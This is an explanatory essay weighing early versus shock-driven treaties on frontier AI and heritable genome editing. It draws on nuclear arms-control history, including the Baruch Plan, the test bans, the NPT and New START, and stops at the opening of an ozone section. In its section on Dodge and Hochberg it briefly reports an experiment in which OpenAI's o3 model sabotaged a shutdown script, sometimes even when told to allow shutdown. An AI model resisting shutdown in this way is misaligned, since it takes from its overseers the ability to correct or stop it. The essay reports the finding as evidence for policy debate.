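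The preparation includes monitoring, because governments can't act on a warning that nobody notices. For AI, they would need tests for dangerous capabilities, reports of incidents and protection for whistleblowers. For heritable editing, the National Academies' commission knew of no international channel for raising concerns about work in another country. People who may have known about He's experiment had no obvious place to report it. The commission proposed a single, easily found body that would take anonymous reports from anywhere and inform the national regulator. One of its models was the World Anti-Doping Agency, which lets anyone report suspected doping.

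Diplomats have also begun to prepare texts on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. EJIL: Talk!'s *Arms Control* reports that on 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument". These elements do not bind any state, but negotiators could start from them if governments suddenly wanted a treaty.

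Preparation is much less burdensome than a halt, and states can do much of it without trusting each other. It also avoids setting a limit before anyone knows what the danger will look like.

The political opportunity for a treaty may never come, though. AI models improve in small steps and people get used to each one, so it is possible that no single event will shock them. The company with the clearest evidence of danger may have commercial reasons to keep it quiet. Even a public accident may change little if many businesses already depend on the system, because governments could treat the accident as one company's mistake and accept a quick repair.

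China tightened its rules after the 2018 scandal over heritable genome editing, but Bao and colleagues note that no comprehensive global treaty on genome editing exists. A draft treaty prepared beforehand could have helped if the obstacle was the lack of a text, but it would have made little difference if states disagreed about what to ban, as Kaan and colleagues think they do.

The opportunity for a treaty may also come too late. If the first disaster is irreversible, as Scher and colleagues fear it would be with superintelligence, no treaty can follow it. An article from Uppsala University (2026), which draws on a database of arms control agreements, makes the less drastic argument that states should act on military AI before armed forces build autonomous systems too deeply into their doctrine for any state to accept limits on them. It proposes that willing states form a coalition without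 waiting for the consensus that UN talks on conventional weapons require.

The article ends with the claim that "the treaties that were never written are the ones most regretted". This claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what an unwritten treaty would have done. A coalition would also leave out the military powers that refused to join, and their restraint may matter most.

### Would limits on AI bind only the honest?

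Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States should not seek such agreements at all. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They say that Anthropic's Claude model wrote most of the article's middle section, on the current state of AI, and that they edited it.

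Dodge and Hochberg argue that a lead in advanced AI is valuable because the technology strengthens a country's economy and armed forces, so any state that wants to be a great power needs its own. They cite Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A state with such a model could attack its rivals' computers on an industrial scale. They expect China to accept limits on such abilities only if it thinks the limits would give it an advantage.

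They see two such advantages behind China's calls for international cooperation on AI, set out in a global action plan in July 2025. The United States leads in the most capable models and the chips that run them, so a limit on everyone would slow it and help China catch up. They also expect China to cheat, as they say it has done under trade agreements by taking the benefits and avoiding the obligations. The Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese organisations broke a treaty that American law forced American companies to follow.

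Dodge and Hochberg compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and with the Soviet Union's poor record in the Cold War. In a particularly clear example, the Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after joining a ban. They add that the honest party loses knowledge as well as weapons, because it stops experimenting with the restricted technology while the cheater keeps learning.

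Inspections might expose a cheater, but Dodge and Hochberg think they cannot work for AI. The same model can help with legal work, online fraud and protein design, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment when its use changed. A country's strength in AI depends on computing time, trained models, skilled engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors could not monitor or cap any of these.

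Dodge and Hochberg also warn that international bodies can spread the technology they are supposed to control. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, and some of the technology and trained staff later contributed to weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg expect a similar result from the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has proposed. They want the United States to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, the tools to make them, cloud access, software and talent, and to develop its own AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that the Western advantage in these supplies could last five to ten years.

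Canfil's history partly supports the claim that limits mainly restrain honest states. The United States gave up a weapon it wanted because its lawyers could not defend keeping it, while the Soviet Union developed novichok partly to get around a treaty. However, Canfil also cites research finding that authoritarian governments are just as concerned about appearing to violate agreements, especially when the accusation is credible and impartial.

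The claim about inspections is weaker, because Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on controlling hardware. If the United States can track advanced chips well enough to keep them from China, inspectors might be able to track them well enough to check a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg admit that the present controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks would weaken a treaty as well as a policy of denial. Inspectors, however, would also need the Chinese government's permission to work inside China.

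A party to a treaty gains by cheating if the advantage is larger than the probability of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Dodge and Hochberg estimate that the probability of getting caught is close to zero for AI. But they acknowledge that in the German case, the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. Better inspections would not have solved that problem, and a treaty on AI would need penalties that its members were willing to impose.

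A more basic objection is that a lead offers no protection if the leader cannot control its own system. Dodge and Hochberg cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told the model to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of the most advanced AI is extremely important, but they recommend moving quickly even though the same evidence is a reason for the leader to slow down.

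Their article also illustrates how a shock can push states apart. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Dodge and Hochberg use the campaign to argue that China's offer to help write common rules is not sincere, though a treaty advocate could present it as a warning that both countries need such rules.

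### A regulated path to heritable editing

Those who fear harm from a ban on heritable editing worry mainly about families with inherited disease. Adashi and Cohen (2025), in *Hippocratic Beneficence*, count more than 10,000 conditions caused by a fault in a single gene, many without effective treatment. In their view, replacing the faulty gene with the normal version is a form of healing like any other in medicine, and it would also protect the patient's descendants. Once the method is safe, refusing to use it would mean giving up a chance to prevent serious disease. But they also say that only flawless editing would justify clinical trials, so their argument is compatible with a temporary halt.

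The legal scholar Kerry Macintosh, in *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium*, opposes even a pause on heritable editing. She argues that states might make the pause permanent, and that researchers might abandon basic work that could have made editing safe. Laws against editing could also stigmatise children born through it. She wants governments to regulate heritable editing only for safety and effectiveness.

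The international commission of 2020 described what a regulated path would look like. The American national academies of medicine and sciences and Britain's Royal Society had convened it, with members from ten countries. It made no judgement on whether any country should allow heritable editing. If a country did, the National Academies' report would limit the first uses to cases that meet all of these conditions:

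- The disease comes from a single gene and causes severe illness or early death.
- The edit changes the harmful variant to a sequence that is common in the population and known not to cause the disease.
- Doctors do not edit and transfer embryos that would have been free of the disease anyway.
- The parents have no other way to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs, or extremely poor chances of doing so.

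The commission defined extremely poor chances as cases where no more than 25% of a couple's embryos would be free of the disease and the couple had already tried at least one cycle of embryo screening without success. If each parent carries one copy of a dominant disease gene, for example, one embryo in four will be free of the disease on average. If both parents have the same recessive disease, such as sickle cell disease, no embryos will be.

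The commission found that nobody could yet edit embryos reliably, so no clinic could have started in 2020. The tools could make unwanted changes, and the edit might reach only some of an embryo's cells. If scientists solved these problems, a national regulator could approve individual cases. The commission's model was Britain's licensing of mitochondrial replacement. In that procedure, doctors use a donor's egg to prevent disease caused by faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy. An international scientific panel would assess the evidence, and another international body would advise before any country moved on to wider uses. Both would only advise, and each country would make the final decision.

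The commission expected about 10 to 20 initial cases, followed by a pause to assess the results. Such a small group could reveal a common harm but not a rare one. If 20 edited children all seemed healthy, the true rate of serious harm could still be almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Cohen and Adashi (2021), in *Legal and Ethical Issues in the Report Heritable Human Genome Editing*, call it a bold step to judge each possible use separately rather than all together. They read the report as accepting some uses, which goes further than the commission's own statement. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos* is more permissive and warns that another set of proposed entry criteria would stifle a young science. Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*, found that expert reports tend to cautiously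 support limited future use in principle, although no country's law clearly allows it.

Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, reply that nobody should use heritable editing for at least ten years. They see little medical need, no proof of safety, and unresolved ethical and governance questions. Three organisations that promote cell and gene therapy, and so are hard to dismiss as hostile to genetic medicine, take the same position. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they repeat their call for a ten-year moratorium and object to companies trying to normalise the practice.

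Recent progress has made the question of timing more urgent. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) calls new work on base editing in human embryos at Columbia University exciting, but argues for a temporary moratorium because the science is moving so fast. Leaving each decision to one country could also let clinics and patients avoid stricter rules at home by going to "regulatory havens", an earlier expert warning that *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* repeats.

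For now, both positions rule out the same pregnancies, because editing is not yet reliable enough to satisfy the commission. They differ on what should end the restraint. A ten-year moratorium would continue even if a safe method appeared after five years, while the commission's path would let a country proceed once it had debated the issue and accepted the evidence.

Jennifer Doudna, a co-discoverer of CRISPR-Cas9 editing, declined in 2019 to sign a call for a moratorium because she thought the time for one had passed. Scientific American reported that she wanted international requirements, with consequences for anyone who broke them. States could put such requirements in a treaty, so a person can consistently reject a moratorium and support a binding agreement.

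### Four disputed questions

Supporters and critics of early treaties have different values, but they also disagree about how states behave. Four of these disagreements concern matters on which history offers evidence:

1. Do states act only after an incident? If they do, advocates can achieve little beforehand except preparation. If states have sometimes agreed earlier, those who wait for a shock are giving up a real chance.

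2. Can anyone check that states keep to the limits? Dodge and Hochberg's case is much weaker if inspectors could find a hidden AI project, and much stronger if they could not. A breach of a ban on heritable editing might be a single pregnancy at a private clinic, which outsiders might not hear about for years.

3. Do treaties change behaviour? Governments may sign only what they already intended to do. In that case soft law could achieve as much with less delay. If treaties do change behaviour, it also matters whether they restrain every party or mainly the law-abiding ones.

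4. Can states correct early mistakes? Kaan and colleagues fear that early rules will become rigid while knowledge is still poor. Regular reviews and a simple method of amendment would reduce that danger, but they would also make it easier for states to loosen a limit that had become inconvenient.

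## How nuclear arms agreements were reached

Nuclear weapons offer the longest record for judging whether states agree on limits only after a shock. That record begins with the shock of August 1945, when the United States revealed the atomic bomb by destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments were discussing joint control within months, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on any limit to their weapons programmes until 1963.

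### The failed plan of 1946

A few people wanted an agreement before anyone had used the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mostly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. That September, two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned the American government that other countries could catch up within four years.

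The atomic bombing of Japan brought such ideas to a much wider audience. Many Americans expected the next major war to destroy whole cities, and atomic scientists formed groups to lobby for international control. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the following month.

A group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the most detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. They thought inspections alone could not stop states from making bombs, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and other nuclear raw materials and run every mine, refinery and plant that could serve a weapons programme. It would spread these plants among several countries so that no state would gain a decisive lead if the arrangement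 collapsed. States could still run ordinary power reactors on fuel that the consultants believed, wrongly, could be made useless for bombs. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of the process, and the report set no date for it to stop making them.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position, and Baruch changed the plan before presenting it. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's information office, the report's drafters had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted that punishment for violators be certain. He also wanted to remove the Soviet Union's veto as a permanent member of the UN Security Council. His plan left mining and refining to private companies and started with a survey of Soviet resources.

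Baruch announced the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

The order of the steps mattered because each proposal required the other side to take its largest risk first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

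Much of the public argument was about the veto, though Zaidi and Dafoe consider it almost irrelevant, as Wallace did at the time. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, and the only real penalty was the threat of war. But Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto issue was essential that he had little room to compromise.

A compromise on both points might still have failed, because Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. He did approve one concession, according to documents from his files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for not mentioning international control, and Stalin let him add a call for special inspection bodies. The Wilson Center warns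 against taking this as a sign that either man wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up his own bomb. In December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

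Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. American officials wanted atomic bombs to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected to stay ahead for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American planners which Soviet plants to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, though they caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

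Some Americans and Britons then proposed to impose control by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to threaten Soviet atomic facilities with atomic bombs unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The American government never tried this. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, its planners did not know where many of the targets were, and it expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe in response. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Ten years later the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

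Even the destruction of two cities did not produce a treaty while one rival had the weapon and the other was determined to get it. Zaidi and Dafoe see several differences between this case and AI, including that private companies play a leading role in AI and that verification is harder. They also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can survive an attack and strike back, whereas they see no such plateau for AI. If they are right, AI rivals may never reach a point like the one at which the superpowers found limits easier to accept.

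### Fallout and the first test ban talks

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in the Castle Bravo test. The explosion was equal to about 15 million tonnes of TNT, while its designers had expected about 8 million. Radioactive fallout spread far beyond the predicted area. It sickened the people of a nearby atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one crew member died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes a May 1954 military study which found that such a bomb could contaminate about 5,000 square miles at levels hazardous to human life.

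A month after the test, on 2 April, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on nuclear explosions. He suggested that states stop testing at once, even if a ban on making and stockpiling the weapons had to wait. He also wanted the nuclear powers to publish what they knew about the weapons' effects, because he thought informed public opinion would do most to bring about a halt. The UN's *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954) includes his proposal as an annex, at India's request. India had no seat on the small subcommittee that negotiated. When the Soviet Union moved to add India, China and Czechoslovakia, the commission rejected the motion by ten votes to one.

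Castle Bravo is a clear example of a triggering incident, but the treaty came nine years later. For the first few years, each side tied a test ban to demands that the other would not accept. The Soviet Union first proposed a ban in May 1955, as part of a general disarmament plan that would have closed all foreign military bases. Until January 1959, the United States and Britain refused to separate a test ban from other arms control measures, such as ending production of bomb material. Between 1953 and 1958, the three countries carried out 231 atmospheric tests.

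Once they dropped these links, the main obstacle was verification. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 to 180 land stations could detect atmospheric explosions of one kiloton (the force of a thousand tonnes of TNT) or more, and identify 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The rest might look like earthquakes, so someone would have to visit the site to check. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened treaty talks that October and stopped testing in early November.

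The negotiators soon disagreed about who would carry out inspections and how often. Moscow wanted a veto over each inspection and suspected that the inspectors would be spies. The suspicion had some basis, since President Eisenhower valued inspections partly as a way to get qualified observers into the Soviet Union. In Washington, critics of a test ban thought up elaborate ways the Soviets could cheat. Kimball and Boese report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that Robert McNamara, later the American defence secretary, recalled a military argument that the Soviets could test weapons behind the moon.

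US Air Force analysts made matters worse by overestimating how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. After new underground tests in 1958, they concluded that far more small earthquakes would resemble explosions than the Geneva experts had thought, so a treaty would need more inspections. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the American work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

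The negotiators nevertheless came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960. They agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which their countries would suspend for a time. Their leaders still had to settle how long the suspension would last and how many inspections to allow, and they were due to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement disappeared. A sudden incident can evidently prevent a nearly finished agreement as well as prompt a new one.

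The halt in testing lasted nearly three years without a treaty. France, which had never joined it, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced it would test again, and did so two days later. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, a record at the time. Any party could end the halt at very short notice, and the same is true of the voluntary moratoria some people propose for AI and heritable editing.

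### What the Cuban missile crisis added

Only underground tests seemed to require on-site inspectors. Each side could use its own equipment to detect explosions in the air, under water and in space. Eisenhower therefore proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one again in September 1961. The Soviet Union rejected both offers and demanded a complete ban. In August 1962 the Americans and British submitted a full treaty text covering all three environments, and the Soviet Union rejected that too.

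In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Nikita Khrushchev and John F. Kennedy both mentioned arms control in the letters that ended the crisis. They agreed on a treaty nine months later, so the crisis may seem to have led to it.

The 1963 test ban treaty was based on a draft written before the Cuban missile crisis. The United Kingdom and United States' *Draft treaty* (1962) is dated 27 August, seven weeks before Kennedy learned of the missiles. *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18* shows the American negotiators Harriman and Fisher still going through the "preamble and six articles of August 27 draft" at the Moscow talks in July 1963. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet side objected to only two provisions, a clause that would have allowed explosions for peaceful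 purposes if the parties agreed and a right to withdraw. The Americans gave up the clause on peaceful explosions in exchange for the right to withdraw. The final text, which the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reproduces, lets a party leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

The crisis did not bring a quick agreement on this text either. At first it revived the talks on a complete ban. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections a year, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had asked for two to four. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten, in conversations held without an interpreter. The Americans later came down to seven, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three. He continued to reject a limited ban until late spring 1963.

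On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech, which Khrushchev praised as the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew his offer of inspections, and the negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. The three governments signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

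Fear of another crisis was probably one of Khrushchev's reasons, and Burr and Montford think it increased interest in a test ban on both sides. But he was also in an open quarrel with China, which was building its own bomb. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, came to think Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join so that China would stand alone. Khrushchev also had a military reason for keeping inspectors out. He wrote in his memoirs that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

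Even before the crisis, Kennedy wanted an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. A worldwide campaign against fallout had also been putting pressure on governments since Castle Bravo. Nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed. The crisis seems to have made both leaders more willing to settle. They could do so quickly because there was already a draft that did not require either side to trust the other or admit its inspectors.

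The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows the effect of the crisis more clearly. During those weeks, the leaders exchanged urgent messages through slow diplomatic channels. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) relates that the Soviet ambassador recalled handing telegrams to a messenger and praying that he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. On 20 June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link.

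The idea of a hotline also predated the crisis. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung traces it to disarmament proposals that both countries submitted in early 1962. Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* notes that an American presidential task force had recommended a hotline in 1961, but that the military and the State Department did not approve. The crisis overcame their objections. This fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows well. The hotline was an easy case, however, because neither country had to give up any weapons.

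The test ban made testing more expensive for the superpowers, since underground tests cost more than atmospheric ones. But Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising extensive underground testing, and both countries kept developing new weapons through underground tests. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also reduced the pressure for a complete ban, because it removed the most visible and hated part of the arms race. States did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has never entered into force. France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

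The treaty counts as early if the harm in question is nuclear war, but not if it is fallout, which had already gone on for years. Burr and Montford cite an American government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

### Places that had no nuclear weapons yet

Three other treaties of the period are the best nuclear examples of anticipatory agreements, because they kept nuclear weapons out of places where nobody had yet put them.

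Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent, along with all nuclear explosions. Seven of the twelve claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party had fired over the heads of British personnel landing there. The treaty froze these claims without settling them, so nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim.

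Twelve countries negotiated the Antarctic Treaty without a disaster to prompt them. Their scientists had worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and the United States then invited the other governments to negotiate. Diplomats held about sixty preparatory meetings over some sixteen months. The treaty gave each of the twelve countries the right to inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this kind of inspection in uninhabited Antarctica while refusing it at home.

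An agreement on weapons in space took longer. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States intended to keep the arms race out of space. By the end of 1963 the two superpowers had the outlines of an agreement, according to the U.S. State Department, and the UN General Assembly had called on all states not to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this binding and extended it to the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not forbid long-range missiles, which pass through space on the way to their targets.

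This treaty did follow some alarming events. The first Soviet satellite frightened Americans in 1957, and in July 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific damaged several satellites. But neither event was an attack from orbit, and no state had stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit.

Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, raised the question of the ocean floor's future in 1967. In 1969 the Soviet Union proposed to ban all military uses of it. The United States wanted to ban only weapons of mass destruction, partly because it relied on underwater listening devices to track Soviet submarines. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 followed the American approach. It forbids states from fixing nuclear weapons to the seabed more than twelve nautical miles from the coast, but does not restrict submarines.

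Sceptics say these agreements succeeded because states gave up little, and the military facts mostly support them. A bomb in orbit would have been harder to maintain and control than a missile in a silo. A launcher on the seabed would have lacked a submarine's ability to move and hide. Each superpower could give up these locations because it already had better ways to deliver the same weapons. Similarly, the parties to the test ban could move their tests underground.

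The explanation doesn't cover every case. In the 1960s the Soviet Union developed a missile that would put its warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circle. The missile could approach the United States from the south, where American radar was weakest, so Soviet planners clearly saw some military value in orbital weapons. The American government decided that tests of the missile did not break the Outer Space Treaty, because the missiles tested did not complete an orbit or carry nuclear warheads. In Antarctica, the claimant states accepted limits on what some of them regarded as their own territory.

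The sceptics' explanation is compatible with the argument that restraint is easier early on, which these treaties support. The treaties also suggest a narrower condition, that governments expect no large advantage from what they give up. Heritable editing comes fairly close to meeting this condition, but frontier AI does not.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its repairs

Of the nuclear arms agreements, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required the most of its members. In March 1963 Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, which he regarded as the greatest possible danger. Nine countries have them today, although nobody can say how many more would have them without the treaty.

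In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, first proposed at the UN that states with nuclear weapons should stop giving them to others. He raised the subject again each year and extended his proposal to bar other states from building or acquiring their own. In December 1961, ten months before the Cuban missile crisis, the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty with both bans.

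The superpowers then spent years arguing about Germany. The United States was planning a fleet armed with nuclear missiles that its European allies would help run, and the Soviet Union feared that this would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made non-proliferation more urgent. A few months later, a committee under Gilpatric advised President Johnson to make it a much higher priority. The United States gave up the fleet, and in August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical draft treaties.

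Under the treaty, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not pass them on. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the UN. In return, all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and should help one another to do so. They must also negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for it.

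Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons gave up much more than those that had them. Some, such as Sweden, had seriously studied building a bomb. The non-nuclear states insisted on review conferences every five years and an initial term of 25 years, which kept some pressure on the nuclear powers. They lost much of that leverage in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

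When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was agreed, five countries already had nuclear weapons, but most other countries had not decided to build them. India, Israel and Pakistan did not join, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Governments improved the system only after it had failed in public. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use, with heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not broken it, but the test showed how easily civilian exports could help a country make a bomb. The following year the main exporting countries began meeting in London, in a group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published common guidelines on what to export and under what conditions.

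These guidelines are soft law. That allowed France, which did not join the treaty until 1992, to take part from the beginning. It also made exceptions easier to grant. In 2008 the group agreed to permit civilian nuclear trade with India, the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

The second failure involved Iraq, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted regular inspections. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors had visited routinely. Those inspectors had checked the material that Iraq declared, but in practice had little means of looking for anything else.

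In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It applies only to states that accept it. More than 140 have done so, but several with significant nuclear activities have not.

Iraq had bought much of its equipment as ordinary industrial goods, so in 1992 the exporters in the Nuclear Suppliers Group extended their guidelines to such dual-use items. The group could act within about a year because it already existed, whereas the new inspection agreement took six years.

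### How often a shock came first

In the table, the years of negotiation run from the first serious proposal or round of talks on each treaty's subject. Other starting points would give different numbers.

| Agreement | Date | Preceding shock | Years of prior negotiation | What states gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 (failed) | Atomic bombing of Japan, 1945 | Under 1 | Nothing |
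| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | None | 1–2 | Military use of the continent |
| Hotline | 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 1–2 | Nothing |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Castle Bravo, 1954; Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 8 | Tests in the air, under water and in space |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | No direct one | 4–5 | Nuclear weapons in orbit and on celestial bodies |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | China's test, 1964 | 10 | The option to build a bomb (most states); the freedom to pass bombs on (nuclear powers) |
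| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | None | 3–4 | Nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | 1978 | India's test, 1974 | 3 | Some exports |
| Additional Protocol | 1997 | Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | 4–6 | Some secrecy about nuclear sites and activities |
| New START | 2010 | None | 1 | Deployed strategic warheads above 1,550 |

States do not always wait for a shock before reaching nuclear arms agreements. When a shock did come first, proposals were usually already circulating. The main exceptions are the two repairs to the non-proliferation system, and both built on institutions that states had set up earlier.

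The table cannot show how much any shock mattered. The Cold War produced so many frightening events that a historian can find one before almost any treaty. The Baruch Plan is also the only failure in the table, which omits the near-agreement of 1960 and the many crises that led to no treaty.

### The treaties in 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments negotiated it in about a year, without a preceding crisis, because an earlier treaty was running out and they had decades of experience counting and inspecting the same weapons. The treaty permitted one extension of up to five years, which they used in 2021.

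In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START. Since the treaty expired in February 2026, neither Russia nor the United States has had a legal limit on its strategic weapons. The Trump administration promised a "new era" of arms control that would include more countries. According to Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, by September it had not engaged constructively with Russia or China. All three countries are modernising their arsenals and trying to fill what they see as gaps in them.

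The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its members can no longer agree on how well it is working. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus document, after those of 2015 and 2022. Shaw and colleagues consider such consensus diplomacy too slow for new technologies. Russia has made repeated nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine, but so far these have not revived arms control as the Cuban crisis did, and the two largest nuclear powers have fewer agreed limits than they had before the war.

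## How the ozone and climate agreements were reached

The negotiators of nuclear treaties after 1945 knew what the weapons could do. The diplomats who dealt with the ozone layer and the climate had to rely on forecasts of damage that scientists could not yet measure. In both cases states began with a framework convention and added binding limits later. The ozone limits worked, and states have phased out about 98% of the chemicals covered, but global greenhouse gas emissions are still close to a record high.

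### An unproven theory and a weak convention

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed ideal industrial chemicals. They don't burn, corrode metal or poison people, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in the ozone talks, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that companies had tested CFCs thoroughly by the usual standards, but that nobody had considered what they might do in the upper atmosphere.

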